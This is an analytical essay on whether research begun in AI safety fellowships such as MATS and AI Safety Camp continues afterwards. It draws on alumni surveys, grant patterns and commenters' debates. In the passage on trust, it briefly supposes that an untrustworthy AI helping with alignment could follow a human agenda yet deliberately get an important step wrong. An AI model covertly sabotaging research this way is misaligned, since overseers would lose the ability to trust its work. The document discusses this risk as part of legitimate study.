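Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies control the computing power. He expected them to keep more of it for themselves once AI can automate research, so that outside efforts would fall behind. Wentworth answered that the companies compete with one another, that it makes economic sense for some to develop models and others to use them, and that alignment research may not be short of computing power anyway.

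Thane Ruthenis thought the companies might still restrict access. A model could become so useful for cyberattacks that selling it would be unsafe, or a company could earn more by using it in-house. He added that if progress sped up enough, a 90-day lag could mean a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Wentworth's reply is strongest for theory, which may need little computing power and can use a model slightly behind the frontier. It is weaker for experiments on the newest models, where Ruthenis's concern about access matters more. A fellow could rely less on either view being right if she published clearly enough for both a company and an outsider to continue her research.

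The hardest objection concerns trust. One commenter, Kajus, pointed out that the idea depends on confidence that the future AI really is trying to help. Another, Haiku, argued that the AI would be misaligned, that safety research starts far behind capabilities research and would almost certainly not catch up, and that the post mainly made people feel better about what they were already doing. Nesov's post partly answers the objection, since a human agenda reduces how much people must rely on the AI's judgement. But this helps only if people can check the work, because an untrustworthy system could follow the agenda and still get an important step wrong on purpose.

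### Kidd's portfolio

In the same Cognitive Revolution interview, the host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether the field still had room for someone whose work would become useful only in 2063. Kidd said it did, for much the same reason as Nesov. If a plan needs decades of technical work, AI labour might compress those decades into a short period, and the more people understand beforehand, the easier it will be to hand the work over to AI. He acknowledged that many people think any AI strong enough to help with alignment would already be dangerous. He thought coding agents had shown that AI can help with software engineering without being dangerous, but that this wouldn't convince people who believe alignment requires good research judgement.

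MATS therefore supports a broad portfolio that includes a few long shots. Kidd said the field had historically gone "really kind of argmaxy on different agendas, which is bad". This is compatible with his 2023 advice, because each newcomer can sensibly choose the plan with the highest value, but if they all make similar estimates, they crowd into the same few agendas. His post asked readers to consider what would happen if everybody used his method.

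He also said that people who are good at developing existing ideas through experiments shouldn't give that up to look for a new paradigm, and that the field's central ideas were still its best bets. He expected most new directions to come from senior researchers. The portfolio therefore gives most fellows a reason to continue a promising line in an established area, and only some a reason to attempt a project that could take decades.

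### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a research line takes four years to complete and is then worth 10, while quick projects over the same four years would be worth 4 in total. If P is the chance that there is enough time to finish the line, and h is the fraction of its value that survives through handover if there isn't, the line's expected value is 10P + 10h(1−P).

| P | Line with no handover value | Line with h = 0.2 | h needed to match quick projects |
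|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | none |
| 0.4 | 4 | 5.2 | none |
| 0.3 | 3 | 4.4 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3.6 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.33 |

At P = 0.5, the long line is the better choice even without handover. At P = 0.2 and h = 0.2, it is worth 3.6, slightly less than the quick projects, and it breaks even with them if h rises to 0.25. If h is above 0.4, the long line is better however short the timelines are.

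Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten roughly corresponds to h = 0.1. At that value, the long line is the better choice only if P is above one third. But P can be higher than an AGI forecast suggests. David Manheim pointed out under Nesov's post that superintelligence could come long after the first systems that resemble AGI, so people may have more time than they think.

The example so far is about starting a line, but the critics' premise is about continuing one. Suppose the fellow started the line anyway, with P = 0.2 and h = 0.2, and a year has passed. If the risk of running out of time is the same each year, her chance of finishing the remaining three years has risen to about 0.3, so the line is now worth about 4.4. Three more years of quick projects are worth 3, plus any handover value from the abandoned start. She should continue unless that handover value is more than about 1.4, even though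 the line wasn't worth starting.

This makes urgency a weaker reason to drop a line than to avoid starting it. The model leaves out a lot, including that a year of work may show the idea is bad, which lowers the 10, and that quick projects can also lose value if AI arrives before anyone uses their results. But a fellow should still count the progress she has already made before she drops a promising line because of short timelines.

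### Whether fellows drop lines because of urgency

There seem to be no data on how urgency affects the choice to continue a research line. MATS's 2024 alumni survey asked about career plans, including how people were weighing immediate impact against building experience. MATS published some of the answers without counting them, and reported no question about whether timelines had made anyone abandon a research line.

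A few of the answers are relevant anyway. One alumnus had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quicker ones, which sounds like what the critics describe. But this person didn't mention timelines, and was most interested in projects that connected with other people's work, so that the results wouldn't be forgotten. Another alumnus wanted to break neural networks down into understandable parts so that interpretability could advance, then agent foundations, and then alignment. That plan would take many years, and its steps have to happen in order.

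A third alumnus credited the programme with "allaying insecurity and maladaptive urgency", and described such feelings as common among people entering the field. This alumnus had been in continuous research dialogue with their mentor for almost two years. The testimonial supports part of the premise, because it suggests that many newcomers feel an unhelpful pressure to hurry, but it also suggests that a fellowship can relieve it. However, it is only one testimonial, and a programme is more likely to publish praise than complaints.

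In 2024, most of the winter cohort applied for an extension, which also gives little sign that urgency stops fellows from wanting to continue. But they were responding to an offer of several more months of support, so this doesn't show what fellows do a year later, after one paper, when they have to find a job or another grant.

MATS could find out more by asking fellows for their AI timelines at the end of the programme and checking two years later whether they had continued their research lines. It would have to compare fellows within the same stream, because those with short timelines may prefer subjects such as AI control. More people are available to carry on the work in those subjects, which could hide any tendency among these fellows to drop lines.

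## What fellows are rewarded for afterwards

A fellow who wants to continue her research line after the programme needs funding. The critics' third premise is that employers, funders and admissions committees reward new finished work, and that she therefore does better to start another small project than to continue the old one.

### What fellows saw as obstacles

MATS asked fellows at the start and end of its winter 2023–24 programme what stood between them and a successful career in AI safety research. At the end, over 60% named their publication record, the most common answer. Funding came second. Fellows named it more often at the end of the ten weeks than at the start, while they named almost every other obstacle less often. MATS noted that fellows had just received a grant when they first answered, so they were probably less concerned about money then.

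At the start, 69% of fellows felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident or very confident.

Mentors evaluated 56 fellows and judged that 43 could get a first-author paper into a top conference within a year, and that 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. Many fellows, then, probably had the ability to write a paper but didn't yet have one to show. That is a strong reason to finish something, but for a fellow halfway through her first study, the obvious thing to finish is that study. The survey supports the premise about finished work better than the premise about new work.

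It also records what fellows believed employers and funders wanted, and those beliefs may be wrong. A few fellows named other obstacles, such as letters of recommendation. One said that coding interviews were a major barrier because they hadn't spent three months practising for them. That much practice would take as long as another fellowship and wouldn't advance any research line.

### Jobs and further fellowships

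Many applications test something other than papers. MATS accepted 15% of its 429 applicants that winter. Of those accepted, 40% had a perfect score on a general programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. Neel Nanda asked his applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in interpretability and show him how far they got. This is a sensible way to choose people for a short programme, but it rewards fast progress on a small question and can't show whether someone would keep working on one question for three years.

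yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, kept a record of the time such applications took. An internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, took an hour for the form and two for a coding test. yeedrag got full marks and was still waiting to hear back. At another programme, a mentor yeedrag hadn't applied to asked for a research proposal as a work test, but no offer followed. This is one applicant's testimony, but it shows how applications can take time from research even when nobody asks for a paper.

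Most people have to apply several times. Each fellowship rejects hundreds of applicants, and sometimes thousands, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* arranges the programmes in levels and puts the acceptance rate at about 20% for SPAR in autumn 2025, for people who applied to three to five projects, and at about 5% for MATS in summer 2026. It describes the main goal of part-time fellowships like SPAR as getting a first strong research result. Fellows who follow this advice have a reason to choose a project they can finish before the next round of applications, and may then have to take up a new mentor's question.

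*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, covers more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and ERA. Of these, 80 (12.4%) had done another fellowship beforehand and 72 (11.1%) did another afterwards. In total, 139 had done more than one, which suggests that about 13 had done one both before and after. Clay found this movement between programmes surprising, because he regarded all nine as late-stage programmes that could lead directly to a job. The share who go on to another fellowship may rise, since his data include people who were still in their first.

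His figures track people, not research questions. A fellow could take an unfinished question to a second programme if a mentor there agreed, but mentors usually have a large say in what fellows work on, so a new programme will often mean a new question. Even so, if only about one fellow in nine does a second fellowship, repeated fellowships can't explain most lapsed research lines.

*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* suggests that fellowships write letters of recommendation for strong candidates they turn down, so that other programmes can spend less time reviewing them. A similar letter from a mentor might help a fellow whose research is promising but not yet ready to publish.

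Papers and jobs often go together. Anthropic advertises that over 80% of its fellowship's first cohort produced papers and over 40% joined the company full-time, so at least half of those it hired must have produced a paper. But Anthropic's researchers had also worked with those hires for months, so the papers may not be why they were hired.

A job can also bring a newcomer into an existing research line. Vanessa Kosoy, a MATS mentor who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, said that an earlier cohort had led to a researcher being hired to work on her agenda. That researcher didn't need to raise money for a line of their own. But a fellow who joins someone else's line may have to drop their own question.

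### Grants and deadlines

Fellows who want to work independently usually need a grant. In *RyanCarey's Shortform*, Carey wrote that grants to individuals, even highly capable ones, usually seemed to last about 12 months, while the largest organisations received money from Open Philanthropy every two to four years. He wanted grants of two to five years, mainly to give people more security, which matters especially to anyone raising children. His post uses Coefficient Giving's former name, Open Philanthropy, so it may be several years old. There is little sign that individuals' grants have become longer since. Epoch AI and Redwood Research recently received multi-year grants, but both are organisations.

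A researcher with a longer grant can get much further before she has to ask for more money. Suppose she needs a finished paper three months before her grant ends, so that she has time to apply for the next one and wait for a decision. If writing takes four weeks and each round of experiments takes two, as in the earlier budget, a six-month grant leaves her nine weeks for experiments, enough for four full rounds. A twelve-month grant leaves her 35 weeks, enough for 17 rounds, or about four times as many.

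Whether she should use four rounds on her old question depends on the next step. If she has a working deception detector and wants to test it on a second model, she already has the code and knows the literature, so she will probably finish sooner than on an unfamiliar subject. If the detector failed and she needs to invent another, four rounds may produce nothing she can show, and a small new project is safer. Short grants discourage slow or risky steps, whether or not they continue an earlier line of research.

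Conference deadlines, which fellows in the 2024 extension planned around, also favour work that can be finished quickly. Reviewers look for novelty, so a fellow's careful check of her first result may count for less than a first result on a new subject, even if the check is more useful to the next researcher.

Some fellows have dependants or large student loans, like the people one commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* had in mind. They may be unable to wait for either kind of decision and may instead take the first suitable job, regardless of how it affects their research.

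### Wentworth's Alice and Bob

In December 2024, Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that rewards like these push the whole field towards easy problems. He imagined two graduates, Alice and Bob, who join MATS or AI Safety Camp or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves into technical governance. Bob spends the same few months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

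Wentworth thought Bob had made no progress on any problem likely to matter for human survival. But funders can easily see that Bob has results and can hardly measure their effect on the world. Wentworth called this pattern streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He didn't try to prove that most of the field does this, and he accepted that the easy problems could be the right ones.

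He also thought that people turn away from hard problems before any funder can discourage them. A newcomer who sees no way to begin goes back to something easier and justifies the choice afterwards. Her friends may then treat the easier work as useful, which is enough encouragement for her to continue.

Wentworth's story fits the third premise less well than it first appears, because Bob continues his research line and is rewarded for doing so, as long as each step produces something visible, while Alice's line lapses. If Wentworth is right, critics should complain about which lines survive, because a field could have many long research lines and still neglect the most important problems.

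One commenter thought Wentworth was far too confident about both examples, and suspected that people often give up on an approach at the first apparent hurdle, as Alice may have done. Others wanted people in her position to publish their failures. One of them said that cognitive neuroscientists had wasted a great deal of effort repeating studies whose null results nobody had reported. But an account of Alice's failure would probably impress an employer less than Bob's results.

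### Slow work and paper grinding

Two commenters on Wentworth's post described the pressure from their own experience. One had quit alignment research and mainly blamed funders and the field's recruiters, who, the commenter said, told newcomers that the field was desperate for talent and then paid only for tangible results in a few narrow areas. The commenter asked for more support for "slow work", which may seem to be going nowhere until many small failures add up to something big. They didn't recommend MATS to everyone, because they thought some people do better when they can think carefully about their direction. They said that trying to just get something done had burned them out that year.

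The other, a researcher who had depended on short grants, replied that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to "paper grind" for longer than they should. This researcher had stopped about six months earlier and was much happier, but would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't made it important to show progress. They advised people with stable funding, such as PhD students, to spend more time learning at the start, because hard problems need a deeper understanding than the easier ones a fellow could complete at MATS.

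Both comments come from people who chose to respond to a post about bad incentives, so they don't show how common the experience is. Neither commenter described dropping a promising research line for a new one, and a researcher can grind out papers on a single question for years.

The second commenter also thought one paper was worth writing because it shows that a person can do safety research, which makes the next application easier. Employers and funders need some evidence of that. Another commenter pointed out that it is hard to decide whom to fund if good work goes years without visible results. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for his research team Dovetail, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew, because he had to vet strangers. Without papers, personal connections might count for even more, which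 would be worse for most newcomers.

If the first paper is worth much more than the second, the pressure should ease once a fellow has published. Short grants can prevent this, because each application needs fresh signs of progress. A commenter called Tsvi imagined a physicist who joined MATS and soon had to apply for the extension, write a grant proposal and work out which organisation to approach, all of which would pull them towards fashionable topics. A defender of MATS replied that good mentors and criticism from peers were extremely valuable, but agreed that fellows ideally wouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early.

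### Reasons not to write papers

Some AI safety researchers, however, feel pressure not to spend time on papers and conferences. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years might feel there was no time to stand around writing. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference, so researchers have less reason to submit them.

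All three run organisations and already have a reputation, so they can skip a conference more easily than a fellow looking for her first job. But a fellow could also publish online, and a blog post might take her a few days instead of four weeks. She could use the extra time for another round or two of experiments on the same question, or she could move on sooner. A hurried post may also be harder for others to build on.

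A job at an AI company can make this problem worse. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed research before publication, mostly for how it might make the company look. This affected which projects people were willing to take on, since they had little reason to spend months on work they might not be allowed to publish. A fellow who joins such a company might continue her old research line for years, but outsiders couldn't build on any results the company kept private.

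## How many alumni stay in the field

A fellow who drops her research question for a job or a new grant may still spend her whole career in AI safety. Programmes have published far more about their alumni's careers than about what became of the research, and most of the career data comes from their own alumni surveys. MATS reports that 75–80% of its alumni work in the field, but other programmes have published less.

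### The MATS survey of 2024

Seventy-two people answered MATS's 2024 alumni survey, or 46% of those who had taken part in its first four programmes, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. When asked about their current work, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% said they were doing independent alignment research. By this measure, 78% of respondents (56 people) were in the field.

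If 72 people were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in all, and 85 of them didn't reply. The share of all alumni in the field therefore depends on x, the share of these 85 who were in it:

share in the field = (56 + 85x) / 157

The share still in the field would be 36% if none of the 85 nonrespondents had stayed, 57% if they were half as likely as the respondents to have stayed, and 90% if all of them had. The true share was probably below the respondents' 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys, although people with demanding research jobs ignore surveys too.

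The two categories also don't fit everyone. One respondent planned to continue working on AI policy in the US government, which is part of AI safety but isn't alignment research. Another was a postdoctoral researcher on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. MATS didn't say which box either of them ticked. Counting policy work would raise the estimates a little, and excluding spare-time work might lower them.

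Few respondents had gone to work on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). MATS first gave the figure as 7% and later corrected it to 1.4%, or one person. Two of the alumni removed in the correction had first replied in September 2024, after the period the statistics covered. MATS argued that adding only those two would be misleading, since several other alumni had also replied late. That is fair, but publishing all the late replies would be useful, because people who answer late may resemble those who never answer.

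Of the 56 people in the field, 21 were independent researchers. Some may have had a year's grant and others a few months' savings. One respondent had been applying for years for AI safety positions that fitted their constraints, and had given up on short-term grants because they were too stressful. Someone in that position could easily be counted as in the field in one survey and out of it in the next.

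MATS also asked about publications, and 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong (45%). The 68% includes people who published only their fellowship project, so it is weak evidence that respondents kept doing research. Most respondents (78%) said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, but only 8% said MATS had made it much better.

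### From 80% to 75%

In January 2026, Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that 80% of MATS's 446 past fellows (about 357 people) had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. He added that some of them were independent researchers with grants, which he considered fine. But such grants usually last a year or less, so "permanent" is too strong a word for their jobs.

By autumn 2026, the MATS website gave a figure of 75% for alumni from before 2026. This figure and the earlier one may not cover the same people or use the same definition, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that one fellow in twenty had left within months.

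| Source | Whom it covers | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 respondents from the first four programmes | Alignment or control job, or independent research | 78% |
| MATS, call for its ninth programme | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Working on AI safety or security | 80% |
| MATS, call for summer 2026 | Alumni, with no cut-off date | Working directly in AI safety or security | About 80% |
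| Kidd, January 2026 | All 446 fellows | Permanent job in AI safety, or a grant for independent work | 80% |
| MATS website, autumn 2026 | Alumni from before 2026 | Working in AI alignment, transparency and security | 75% |

When MATS advertised its ninth programme, it gave the 80% figure only for alumni who had graduated before 2025. In its call for summer 2026, MATS gave about the same figure for alumni in general, and Kidd applied it to all 446 fellows. MATS may have recounted each time and got the same answer, or the figure may have come from one count of the older alumni and people may have dropped the cut-off date when repeating it.

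If so, newer alumni could account for the whole difference. Suppose a third of the pre-2026 alumni graduated in 2025, and 80% of the older ones still work in the field. The overall share falls to 75% if 65% of the 2025 graduates do. A figure of 65% would be unsurprising, since some 2025 graduates would still be looking for a job after their extension.

A change of definition could also lower the share by five points. In the 2024 survey, the share in the field is 49% without independent researchers and 78% with them, a gap of 29 points. Among 446 fellows, five points is about 22 people. The count could fall by that many if MATS stopped including people between grants, or doctoral students whose theses are only loosely related to safety. Some alumni have surely left the field as well, but the published figures don't show how many.

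MATS does not appear to have published the data behind the percentages, which would settle this. When a reader asked how many alumni had gone to AI companies, Kidd wrote in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that MATS was separately looking up where each alumnus worked. He said the survey was incomplete but the information was usually public. If the later percentages come from that search, they are better evidence than the survey because they include alumni who did not answer it.

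They would also narrow the range for the early alumni. For 75% of the first four cohorts to be in the field, x in the formula above would have to be about 73%, close to the 78% among respondents. So if the website's figure is right and also holds for the early cohorts, people who didn't answer the survey stayed in the field nearly as often as those who did.

Kidd also thought that 98% of past fellows had some kind of work. If so, most of those outside AI safety are working in other fields and could still return.

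The share of alumni who stay in the field may change as MATS grows. Kidd cited an estimate that the AI safety field grows by about 25% a year. MATS now runs three cohorts a year and may produce alumni faster than the field adds positions. If so, a smaller share of alumni would find positions unless they displaced other applicants. But Kidd also said organisations had the money to hire and struggled to find candidates who met their standards, so the limit on hiring may be the quality of candidates.

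### The MATS survey of 2025

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. A website about how MATS selects its fellows has an analysis of 106 of them, from people whose latest programme was in summer 2023 or later. The analysis is unsigned, but whoever wrote it had MATS's application data and was making recommendations for the autumn 2026 cohort, so it probably came from MATS staff or someone working for them.

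The analysis gives inconsistent employment figures in its written conclusions and its table of results. According to the conclusions, between 50% and 80% or more of the respondents in each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation. In the table, the lowest share for any cohort is 83%, and the total is 101 of the 106 people.

The table also lists 86 of the 106 at a frontier lab, including all 18 people in the newest group, who had only just finished the main programme or begun an extension. That figure is very hard to believe. Around the same time, MATS was advertising that more than 200 of its older alumni worked in AI safety at organisations including AI companies, nonprofits, a think tank and a government institute. The author counted missing answers as "no", but that would make the shares too low, not too high. Perhaps the column records something other than an employer, such as where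 the fellow's mentor worked. The employment results are best ignored until somebody explains the discrepancy.

The publication results are more plausible. The table below adds up the counts for each programme, including people who went on to its extension.

| Latest programme | Respondents | Published anything since MATS | Paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 to summer 2024 | 43 | 79% | 47% |
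| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% | 18% |

Later cohorts have had less time to publish, so their lower percentages don't show that fellows are getting worse at it. The summer 2025 fellows answered the survey during the programme or within weeks of its end, while the oldest group had had one to two years to publish. A fair comparison would measure every cohort at the same point, such as 18 months after the main programme. The percentages are also probably too high for all three groups, because alumni who have published are more inclined to fill in a survey about their achievements.

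### What alumni credit to MATS

Alumni also reported in the surveys how MATS had helped them. In 2024, the question was about job applications in which they had got past the first round. Of those who answered, 49% said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them career capital that employers could recognise, and 8% said it had made no difference.

Better skills were the most common single answer in both surveys. In 2025, 32 people named them, 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. But according to the written conclusions, connections and a stronger CV dominated the list, and skills came up less often. That is true only if the CV, connections and reference answers are counted together, which gives 75 mentions.

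In 2024, MATS alumni rated fellow participants more highly than any other part of the programme, with 82% calling them the most valuable part or a significant portion of the value, compared with 72% for mentorship. The mentors who provided less value generally had little time or little mentoring experience. Among alumni, 63% had met a research collaborator, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about. One person found the experience slightly negative overall because it had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community.

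All these benefits help a person in any part of the field. A fellow who learned to run experiments on language models, or who got a good reference from a mentor, can use that to work on another question. Collaborators are perhaps the best sign that a research line will last, because two people who like working together may continue with the same problem. But 46% of alumni said they would benefit from more introductions to collaborators.

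Alumni can't know what would have happened to them without MATS. MATS selects people who already have some ability and a strong interest in AI safety, so some would have found a job in the field anyway. For the summer 2026 cohort, about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places, and about 600 reached the final stage. As with the extension, the best comparison would be with those who narrowly missed out. If 60% of them also worked in AI safety two years later, a rate of 75% among fellows would be much less impressive.

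### AI Safety Camp

In 2024, the research consultancy Arb Research tried to estimate this kind of difference for AI Safety Camp. It looked up 101 participants from the fourth to sixth camps, all of which ran online, and searched for those who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. It didn't count the camp project or any follow-up to it.

Arb found 21 such people. Some already had research experience in AI or a related field, so they might have moved into safety without the camp. Excluding them left eight people, or 8%, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. Arb concluded, with 70% confidence, that future camps would convert 5% to 10% of participants.

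Arb's 8% is far below the MATS figures, but MATS counted everyone who was in the field, including people who would have been there anyway, whereas Arb tried to count only those the camp had brought in. Someone who was already a safety researcher before the camp and still is one doesn't count toward Arb's 8%.

In Arb's survey, which is a closer comparison, 17 of 24 respondents (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. But only about a tenth of the camp's 249 past participants had replied. Applying the same bounds as for MATS gives a range of 7% to 97%, which is too wide to be useful. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal to their starting alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going.

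Arb also calculated the cost per new researcher, assuming 100 participants a year and an annual budget between $60,000 and $300,000, the range the organisers had proposed. The two middle rows below are Arb's. The others apply the same method to Arb's lowest survey-based estimate, which assumes that the camp converted none of the people who didn't reply, and to all 21 people with a first publication.

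| Share who become new researchers | Cost each at $60,000 a year | Cost each at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | about $37,000 | about $187,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 21% | about $2,900 | about $14,400 |

In its summary, Arb gave a range of $12,000 to $30,000 and compared it with about $53,000, the average yearly rate of Long-Term Future Fund grants that involved learning new skills for AI safety. The camp looks cheap by comparison, but Arb warned that the two serve people at different stages. Someone who publishes a first paper after the camp may still need a fellowship or a grant before they can work independently, and the table doesn't include those costs.

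This also leaves out the participants' time. At ten hours a week for three months, 100 people put in about 13,000 hours. With five to ten new researchers a year, that is 1,300 to 2,600 hours of mostly unpaid work per researcher. The other participants' time isn't necessarily wasted, since they may have learned something useful or found out within three months that research didn't suit them.

Arb disclosed at the start that the camp's organisers had commissioned the assessment. Two of Arb's founders had also attended the camp, and Arb presented one of them, Gavin Leech, as typical of the researchers the camp produces. These ties are reasons for caution about Arb's judgement calls, such as which eight of the 21 had changed direction. But Arb also published its less flattering estimates, and looking people up avoids the worst problem with surveys. Sam Holton, who co-wrote the assessment, had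 expected almost no evidence of real career changes but found several clear cases. He and his co-author didn't try to judge the quality of anyone's research.

### Other programmes

Other fellowships have published less comparable information. PIBBSS described the work of all twelve fellows in its 2024 summer fellowship and highlighted six of them. One fellow was offered a postdoctoral position, and an assistant professor of mathematics planned to keep collaborating with interpretability researchers. PIBBSS wrote that several fellows had found ways to continue their research at universities or research organisations, but gave no number. Another fellow spent the three months preparing to write journalism about AI safety, which only some definitions would count as staying in the field.

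ERA has described what some of its early fellows went on to do, but said it didn't intend this as proof of the programme's impact. It was evaluating impact separately and said it might publish the results. Profiles like these show what careers are possible after a fellowship, but a programme can always find a few successful alumni to write about.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay roughly estimated how many alumni work in AI safety, using a dataset that doesn't depend on who answers a survey. He extracted the data with AI tools and used his own judgement, rather than a formal definition, to decide who counted. He advised readers to treat the results as only directional. He also estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams, though some of them may do policy or security work rather than capabilities work.

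In his data, almost a third of the fellows at ERA and at Talos, a European AI policy programme, did another fellowship before or after. Someone in a second fellowship is still working on AI safety, but may not have a job in the field a year later. A programme that counts such people as having stayed will report a higher share than one that waits until they have settled into a longer-term position.

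### The same people, but not always the same questions

These figures don't show whether anyone kept working on their original question. Arb's 21 include people who dropped their camp project and published on another subject, but not people whose only publication after the camp was a follow-up to that project. This made sense because Arb wanted to know whether people had become researchers in their own right. Its closest measure of continuation was the total of outside grants to follow-on projects, about $600,000.

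In the 2024 MATS survey, one respondent was in the first year of a doctorate at Oxford and was continuing research that had grown out of MATS. Another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a PhD project. A third was doing an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp, which may or may not have been related to their earlier work. MATS chose these descriptions as examples and didn't count how many of the 56 people in the field had continued their original question.

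A high share of alumni could easily stay in the field even if most of them changed subject. Kidd has described a common path through MATS, where a fellow who doesn't know what to work on tries a problem that experts consider worthwhile and gets to know that subfield well and a dozen others a little. He thinks this is a good thing, and such a fellow may well go on to work in one of the other subfields.

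## Which research lines outlast the fellowship

The critics' fourth premise is that most research lines begun in fellowships lapse. Nobody appears to have published a study that follows every line from one cohort and records which continued, so there is no rate to confirm or refute the premise. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay counted 13 links between MATS and SPAR, but these track people's moves between the programs, not whether their research lines continued.

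The evidence that does exist consists of publication counts, some figures on grants and the histories of individual lines.

### Papers and citations

The closest thing to a whole-cohort measure is a tracker of MATS alumni's publications. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses the tracker's 584 entries, which cover fellows from the fifth programme to the ninth. The breakdown by cohort adds up to only 382 people, probably because anyone who did both a main programme and an extension has two entries. The table leaves out the ninth programme, whose fellows had only about six months to publish.

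| Programme | Published, no extension | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Sixth (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Seventh (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Eighth (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

In every programme, fellows who had an extension published more often than those who didn't. MATS's retrospective on the 2024 extension didn't include this comparison. The comparison is still unfair because of how MATS chose fellows for the extension.

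A publication also doesn't mean the research line continued. The first paper from an extension usually just completes the fellowship project, and later papers may be about something else. The median fellow in the sixth programme's extension had three publications, which could all belong to one research line or be three unrelated studies.

A single paper can also account for most of an average citation count. The 25 fellows in the fifth programme's extension averaged 46 citations, but one paper with 1,000 citations would alone bring the average to 40. Many citations only list a paper among earlier work, yet they count as much as citations from studies that reuse its experiments.

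Both measures miss research that continues without a paper. A fellow might write software that others use for years, or join a company that keeps her results private. If a researcher she doesn't know takes up her question, the new papers appear under that researcher's name.

### A way to measure continuation

A programme could start from a list of its projects instead. MATS already has one, because every fellow presents at the closing symposium. For each project, the programme would record the question, the method, the mentor and where to find the code. It would also record whether the project opened a new line of research or joined an existing one, since a mentor's established line is much more likely to survive.

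Two years later, researchers would look for and read later work by the fellow, the mentor and anyone else. A project would count as continued if later work depended on it, for example by using its code, starting from its result or checking its main finding. Two people should judge each case separately, because it will often be unclear how much a study depends on an earlier one. The researchers could then ask the fellows and mentors about the unclear cases, and ask those who stopped why they did.

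Some projects would remain untraceable. Suppose that of 100 projects, 35 clearly continued, 25 stopped according to the people involved, and 40 left no trace. The share that continued would lie between 35% and 75%. Leaving out the untraceable projects would give 58%, which looks more precise but assumes that they continued at the same rate as the rest.

This wouldn't take much work. If the two readers each spent two hours on every project, 100 projects would take 400 hours, less than one fellow works in twelve weeks. MATS also has much of the data. MATS (2026) describes 31 analyses that link people's applications to their mentors' evaluations and their later publications. MATS could add each fellow's project and its outcome without building a new system.

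The European Union already tracks researchers' careers in a similar way. According to the European Commission's *End-of-fellowship surveys reveal career paths of MSCA alumni* (2025), researchers in its Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme must fill in a questionnaire right after their fellowship and a second one two years later. UKRO's *Results of the MSCA End of Fellowship Evaluation Questionnaires Under H2020* reports over 21,000 replies to the first questionnaire since 2018 and nearly 2,500 to the second. The second number is lower partly because some projects had only just finished or were still running. AI safety fellowships could send their fellows similar questionnaires about what became of their research, but these would miss work that others had continued without telling the fellows.

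### Follow-on grants

Arb Research counted roughly $600,000 in follow-on grants to AI Safety Camp projects. The median funded project first received $20,000, and some received over $100,000. Arb estimated that supporting an AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year, so the median first grant would pay one person for three months, or about 520 hours. A camp team of four puts in about as many hours, so a typical grant roughly doubled the effort spent on a project, which is enough for a second study but not for a long research line.

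At Arb's rate, the $600,000 would pay for one researcher for seven and a half years. Arb did not say how many projects shared the money. If the average grant was $50,000, twelve projects received one, out of the dozens that teams had completed at the camp. On that assumption, at least half of the projects either continued without a grant or did not continue.

The total may be too low. A participant in the sixth camp noticed that the organisers' list of grants left out his project. He recalled that it had received a first follow-up grant of $125,000 and more funding later. Other teams may also have had grants that nobody recorded.

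MATS reported that 49 of 106 respondents to its 2025 alumni survey had received funding since the programme. The share was 77% among fellows from summer 2024 or earlier and 25% among later fellows, who had had less time to apply. But the results don't show whether the funding was for the research question they had worked on in the programme, and they come from the same table as the implausible figures on employers.

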